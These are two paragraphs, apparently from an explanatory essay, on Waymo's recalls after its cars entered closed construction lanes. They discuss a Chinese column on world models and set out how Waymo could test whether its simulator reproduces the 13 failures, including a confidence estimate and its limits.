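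In the Chinese technology column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, 具身研习社 (2026) assumes that Waymo's training system included floods and roadworks, which neither recall report confirms. The column's warning against treating the recalls as simply a defect of world models is a better point. Missing a closure sign is closer to a perception failure, and prioritizing the wrong hazard is closer to a planning failure, even though both put the car in the same closed lane. The column argues that developers should turn each road failure into new tests, because no simulator will include every combination in advance.

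Waymo could answer part of the question by rebuilding the 13 construction events in its world model and running the software its cars used at the time. If the simulated car entered the closed lanes in all 13, and the events were independent, the company could be 95% confident that the simulator reproduces at least 79% of such failures. The evidence would be weaker than that because seven of the events happened in one region on one day. Waymo would also need to include closures that the same software handled correctly, to check for false alarms. Even a perfect result would not show whether its testers would have thought of those scenes before the cars encountered them.
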